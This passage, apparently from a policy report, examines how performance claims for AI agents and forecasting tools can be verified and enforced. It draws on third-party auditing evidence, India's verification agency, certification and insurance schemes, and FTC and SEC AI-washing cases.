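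Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial they ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

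Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants responded by polluting less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial does not show how much each contributed. Someone else can also repeat a physical measurement of pollution a few days later. But the result is strong evidence that auditors who depend on the companies they audit may lie on a large scale, even when the law requires the audit.

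| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | How a seller can avoid a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulbert's original Digest | The Digest chose whom to rate | Readers | It can't |
| GIPS verification | The firm | The firm | Decline verification |
| India's agency | SEBI recognises it | The seller | Stay out, or fail to report picks |
| Gujarat's trial | A random draw | A central fund | It would need to deceive the repeat check too |

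India's system adopts part of the Gujarat reform. Sellers pay for verification, but they cannot shop around for a lenient verifier because SEBI has recognised only one. The verifier uses exchange prices and a public method, so it has much less room to favour a seller than an auditor who records pollution readings.

With only one verifier, sellers cannot shop around for a lower price. SEBI's framework allows other rating agencies to apply to become verifiers. Competition might reduce fees, but it would also let sellers choose the least strict verifier. SEBI could avoid this by setting the fees and assigning sellers to verifiers at random.

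For now, an oversight committee monitors the charges and commissions an audit of the system every six months. SEBI changed the committee's make-up in April 2026 after the agency and the exchange reported difficulty forming it. Independent members must outnumber those from the agency and the exchange, but SEBI counts representatives of the regulated firms as independent. These representatives have good reason to argue for lower fees and looser rules.

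### Certificates for AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents can already buy certificates. AIUC-1, for example, is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 and combines certification with insurance. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and wider harm to society. Outside auditors examine the seller's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. The tests are repeated at least every three months, which suits products whose sellers often replace the underlying model.

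The seller pays for the certificate. The requirements are public, but buyers normally have to ask the seller for the detailed test results.

An AIUC-1 certificate is closer to GIPS verification than to India's system, because it covers a company's controls, not its advertised figures. A certified agent may be unlikely to leak a customer's card number but may still resolve only half of the queries it receives. If a seller printed the certificate beside "resolves 76% of queries", some buyers would probably assume the auditors had checked the 76%. Under the FTC's test, the seller could be liable for that implied claim.

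Some independent tests measure results but let sellers keep bad ones private, as Vals AI's legal research study did. Organisers allow this because some companies would otherwise refuse to take part. A reasonable compromise would be to publish how many products withdrew, as India does with the number of algorithms.

### Insurance as a check on claims

Insurers have a better reason than auditors to test strictly, because they lose money when a product fails. In the 1890s, American fire insurers supported the electrical testing laboratory that became UL. If the laboratory approved a dangerous lamp, the insurers could have to pay for the fire.

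Some insurers now cover the performance of AI systems. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered to back AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might cover the resulting losses, but it would not pay if the chatbot's accuracy had been 85% from the start, whatever its seller had advertised.

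Buyers could learn a lot about an AI agent from the price of insuring its performance. Suppose a policy pays $1 million if the agent's success rate for the year falls below 80%. An insurer that puts the chance of a payout at 2% needs to charge at least $20,000, and one that puts it at 20% needs to charge at least $200,000. A buyer who saw the higher price would know that a well-informed company doubted the agent.

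Buyers rarely see these prices, though, and the seller can choose a threshold well below its advertised figure. A company that claims 95% accuracy but insures itself only against falling below 80% has shown confidence only that its accuracy will be at least 80%. Sellers would inform buyers better by advertising the threshold, the maximum payment and who receives it. A policy that reimburses the seller for lawsuits is little help to a shop whose losses are too small to sue over.

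### A log for a forecasting tool

India's system would transfer easily to a tool that forecasts share prices. Suppose a company scores 2,000 shares every morning and runs 12 versions of its model. It would register every version when it enrolled and commit to a rule for turning scores into picks, such as "buy every share that scores at least 70 and hold it for six months". Otherwise it could choose the most flattering rule after seeing the results.

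The company would send all 12 sets of scores to the verifier before the market opened each morning. If it did not want to reveal them to anyone who had not paid, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of scores. Nobody can work out the scores from a well-made hash, but changing even one score would produce a different code. When the company released the file six months later, anyone could confirm that it was the original.

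The verifier would then calculate the results from the exchange's prices. If 12 versions had run, and the best beat the index by nine percentage points while the worst trailed it by seven, the advertisement would have to state the number of versions and that range. It should also give the median result and the number of versions the company had retired.

A hash proves only that a file existed at a certain time. A dishonest company could publish hashes of 1,000 different files and later reveal only the one whose predictions came true. The verifier therefore has to register each product in advance and accept only one file a day for it. It must also stop a company from enrolling the same model under several names, perhaps by asking who owns each seller.

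Running such a log should cost much less than the fees in India suggest, because a computer can do nearly all the work. Most of the remaining expense would come from identifying sellers, handling disputes and checking that subscribers received the same scores as the verifier.

### When someone has to judge the result

A verifier can get past share prices from a stock exchange, but no similar institution can confirm whether an AI agent decided a refund request correctly. If the agent granted a $200 refund, a payment company could confirm that the customer received the money, but not that the shop's policy allowed the refund.

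Part of the log would still work, because the agent could register each request with the verifier on arrival, before anyone knew the outcome. This would prevent the seller from dropping difficult cases later. Invoices offer a second check on the total number of requests if customers pay for each one. The seller would also have to enrol all its customers or disclose how many it had left out.

The outcomes need human judgement, and the repeat measurements in Gujarat are a useful model for checking them. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests in a month and its seller reports that it handled 82% correctly. A verifier could pick 400 of those requests at random and have trained reviewers grade them without seeing the seller's grades. If the reviewers also arrived at 82%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. At six minutes a request, the grading would take 40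 hours.

This would expose a seller whose real rate was 60%, but it would not settle a dispute between two sellers claiming 82% and 84%. Reviewers also disagree, as METR found when software maintainers rejected human-written code that their projects had already accepted.

Rare errors are harder to measure. Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment in 0.6% of cases, and a reviewer catches all of these but also wrongly objects to 1% of the correct payments. The reviewer would report an error rate of about 1.6%, almost three times the true figure. A second reviewer could re-examine every flagged case, which would take little time because there would be so few. But a sample of 400 would contain only two or three wrong payments on average, so the verifier would need a much larger sample to measure the error rate.

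The reviewers also need the shop's refund policy and access to conversations that may contain personal details, so they may find it easier to work inside each customer's systems and send the verifier only their grades. A large buyer could do without the verifier and check 400 of its own requests every month, which would measure the agent on the work the buyer is paying for. Small shops could not easily afford this, so they would benefit most from a shared verifier that the seller had not chosen.

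## Penalties, refunds and deterrence

A verifier may find that an AI agent handles 60% of refund requests when its seller advertises 82%, but it cannot make the seller withdraw the figure or repay customers. Regulators and courts can order the seller to do both, and they can also fine it or ban its owners from the business. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they have against Nate's founder.

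An order to stop making misleading claims protects only future buyers. Refunds help past buyers, but a seller that only returns the money it took is no worse off than if it had never made the claims. Fines are meant to make misleading claims unprofitable, and bans keep the same people from starting again under another company name.

The SEC can fine a firm for a first offence, as it did with Delphia and Titan. The FTC usually cannot if the company has broken only Section 5's general ban on deception. It can order the company to stop, and seek fines if the company disobeys. Workado therefore paid nothing for its 98.3% accuracy claim, but it could be fined for repeating it.

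### The FTC's two routes to refunds

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. For about forty years, courts also let the agency ask for money in the same lawsuit. According to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency obtained the "overwhelming majority" of its refunds in fraud cases this way.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the shortcut in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, whom the FTC accused of deceptive payday lending, to pay $1.27 billion. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for a unanimous Court that an injunction concerns future conduct, not past gains. Congress passed Section 19, which allows refunds under certain conditions, two years after Section 13(b). It probably would not have done so if the FTC could already get the same money without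 meeting those conditions. The FTC now accepts that the decision was correct and has asked Congress to change the law.

Under Section 19, the route to refunds depends on what the seller broke:

- **The general ban on deception.** The FTC must first win an administrative case and obtain a final order. It must then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.
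- **A specific FTC rule.** The agency can go straight to court and ask for refunds.

The first route is especially hard in cases about missing evidence. Workado repeated a figure from a real test without checking whether it applied to customers' texts, which a court might consider careless but not dishonest. In the Cox Media case, the FTC alleged only violations of the FTC Act. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) notes that the agency would have had a "limited path" to money if Cox and its two partners had not settled.

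Air AI was different because the FTC accused it of breaking the rules on business opportunities and telephone sales. A company that advertises a customer-service agent on its website might not break any such rule, even if its claims are just as false. A rule on performance claims for AI agents would therefore let the FTC obtain refunds faster, even if it banned nothing new. The agency's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy would not have this effect, because Section 19 (*15 USC 57b*) excludes even interpretive rules.

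### Sums ordered and sums due

| Case | Regulator | Sum ordered or agreed | Sum due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI | FTC | $18 million | $50,000 |
| Cox Media and two partners | FTC | $930,000 | $930,000 |
| DoNotPay | FTC | $193,000 | $193,000 |
| Workado | FTC | None | None |
| Titan | SEC | $1,042,454 | $1,042,454 |
| Rimar's owner and a board member | SEC | $523,611 | $523,611 |
| Delphia | SEC | $225,000 | $225,000 |
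| Presto | SEC | None | None |
| Pieces | Texas | None | None |

The $18 million judgment against Air AI is by far the largest, but the FTC suspended nearly all of it because the company and its owners could not pay. The suspension depends on their sworn statements about their finances, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and the remaining $50,000 is due within 60 days.

The payment to Air AI's customers is half the top price of a single licence. Air AI took about $19 million from them, so they will recover about 26 cents for every $100. If the FTC divides the money in proportion to losses, a customer who lost $250,000 will get about $660.

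According to the FTC, Air AI was making false claims by February 2023. The FTC sued in August 2025 and filed the settlement with the court on 24 March 2026, about 37 months after the first claims. Only seven of those months came after the FTC sued. Workado's case took almost two years from the first claim to the final order, and Cox Media's took about three. An AI company may replace its model several times in that period.

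Delay can also prevent refunds. The FTC normally has three years from a violation to seek refunds under Section 19. If it had sued Air AI a year later, it might have been unable to seek refunds for the earliest buyers.

Partly suspended judgments are common outside AI too. The FTC's testimony lists one of $16.7 million against a student-debt company and another of $7 million against an addiction clinic. It also describes a debt-relief case in which a court halted the alleged scheme early with a temporary restraining order. The individuals involved later agreed to hand over assets worth about $12.8 million, and the FTC was seeking another $6.2 million that the court had frozen. Acting early may have helped, since a regulator cannot return money that the seller has already spent, but one case doesn't prove it.

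The ban on Air AI's owners may protect future buyers better than the payment compensates past ones. The owners can no longer sell business opportunities, including the licences. They can still sell companies a phone agent for in-house use, provided they describe it truthfully.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a false claim earns a seller $1 million and the chance of getting caught is one in five. If the seller only has to give back the $1 million when caught, it can expect to keep $800,000. It would expect to lose money only if the total payment exceeded $5 million. In the R&W case, the Fifth Circuit told the CFTC to start from profits when setting a penalty, but a penalty based on profits is too small to deter false claims unless regulators catch nearly everyone or add a large fine.

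Many small companies could not pay $5 million. They would pay only what they had left, so raising the maximum fine would do little to deter them. Personal bans and prison sentences do not depend on how much money the company has. Larger companies have more to lose from fines, publicity and years of supervision.

### Rytr and the change in FTC policy

In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and consider cancelling any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cancelled the first, its order against Rytr, in December 2025, according to Inside Privacy. The order had banned Rytr from offering any AI service for writing customer reviews.

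The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that a supplier can be liable for someone else's deception if it provided deceptive marketing material, sold something inherently deceptive, or knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the product to deceive. The agency concluded that its complaint against Rytr met none of these conditions. Some users had generated thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one.

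The FTC also wrote that it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. After the Rytr decision, it reached settlements with Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox Media. By DLA Piper's count, Cox Media was the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024, and seven of the last eight concerned claims made to businesses. The change has mainly helped developers of general tools that other people might misuse, and has done little for sellers that exaggerate their own products.

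### The 2026 investigation

The FTC is also investigating much larger companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the probe began in summer 2026 and that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, adds that the FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October and that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials.

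On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

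These demands are for gathering evidence and do not allege a specific false claim by either company. The investigation focuses on safety, so it may have little to do with accuracy figures or benchmark scores, though the request for marketing materials means it could cover them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC explicitly asked OpenAI in an earlier demand for all advertising about its products' capabilities and accuracy.

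### Suits by competitors, customers and shareholders

Private lawsuits could fill some of the gaps that regulators leave. The Lanham Act, a US federal law, lets a company sue a competitor if it loses business because of the competitor's false advertising. Competitors are well placed to sue because they understand the product and can often afford to test it. But a company that calculates its own resolution rate generously has good reason to avoid a dispute over how that rate should be defined.

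Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under state consumer laws or for breach of contract. Their losses are often too small to justify a lawsuit. Someone who paid Workado $49 a month for a year spent $588, which would not cover much of a lawyer's time. Air AI's customers had lost enough to make suing worthwhile, and some sued before the FTC acted, but the company still ended up owing $18 million it could not pay.

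Shareholders sue when a company's share price falls after bad news and they believe it had misled them. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) counts the federal class actions related to AI:

| Period | AI-related class actions |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 16 |
| First half of 2026 | 15 |

Cornerstone says the number of cases is on pace to reach 30 in 2026. That projection could easily be wrong. The same method would have predicted 24 cases for 2025, by doubling the 12 from the first half, but the year ended with 16.

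The AI cases made up 13% of the main class actions in the first half of 2026 but 73% ($385 billion) of the associated losses. Those losses are the fall in the companies' market value when the alleged truth came out, not harm that a court has found. Six of the 15 cases concerned data centres or hardware, so the count also overstates how many suits were about what an AI product could do.

Shareholder suits also miss many relevant sellers, including Workado and Air AI, which had no publicly traded shares. A successful suit compensates people who bought the company's shares, so a shop that bought its disappointing agent gets nothing.

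### Whether enforcement changes what sellers advertise

The number of cases is a poor measure of deterrence. Thirteen FTC cases could mean that the agency is investigating more or that more companies are lying, and a drop in cases could mean that sellers have become more honest or that the agency is investigating less.

Individual cases are only slightly more informative. Most of the advisers that the SEC charged in April 2024 over hypothetical performance had corrected their practices before its enforcement staff contacted them. Earlier cases such as Titan's may have prompted these corrections, but so could routine internal reviews. Enforcement did not deter Gregory Gramalegui, who misrepresented his trading results again after the CFTC had ordered him to stop.

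A better test would compare archived copies of advisers' websites from before and after the SEC's first Marketing Rule cases. Advisers registered only with a state would be a useful comparison group because the rule does not cover them. If backtests disappeared from the websites of SEC-registered advisers but not from those of state-registered advisers, enforcement would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to check emails and sales calls, because a seller can remove a claim from its website and keep making it by email or phone.

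### Approval before sale

Since refunds often come late or not at all, a regulator could instead require approval before sale, as the US does for new drugs. Losses like those of Air AI's customers are the strongest argument for this. A reviewer who asked how many licensees had earned the advertised amounts could have stopped the sales before anyone paid $100,000. Approval would also help small buyers who cannot test an agent themselves.

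The main argument against requiring a review is that the cost falls hardest on new companies. Suppose a review costs $100,000. For a seller with 12,000 customers, such as the company that sells Fin, that is about $8 per customer. For a start-up with 50 customers, it is $2,000 per customer, which may keep it out of the market. Established sellers would then face less competition, and buyers could pay more for worse products.

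Software also changes much faster than drugs. If a review took three months and the seller replaced its model every three months, customers would always be using an outdated version. Letting sellers update without a new review would solve this, but the approval would then be weak evidence about the product on sale. Reviewers would also need reliable tests, and specialists have repeatedly found serious flaws in popular benchmarks.

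A regulator could require approval for performance claims but not for the products themselves, much as India does with past investment returns. A new adviser there can still start business without a verified record, but the fees for verification have drawn complaints and few sellers have enrolled. In the United States, requiring approval would also face the constitutional objection that defeated registration for publishers in *Taucher*, because it would delay truthful claims as well as false ones.

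For expensive products that customers pay for in advance, a bond would more directly address the problem of sellers having no money left for refunds. The seller would deposit a share of its sales with an independent party, which would hold it for that purpose. A 10% bond on Air AI's $19 million would have preserved $1.9 million, or 38 times what its owners must now pay. An honest start-up with $200,000 in sales would have to set aside $20,000, which could strain its finances, but it would get the money back.
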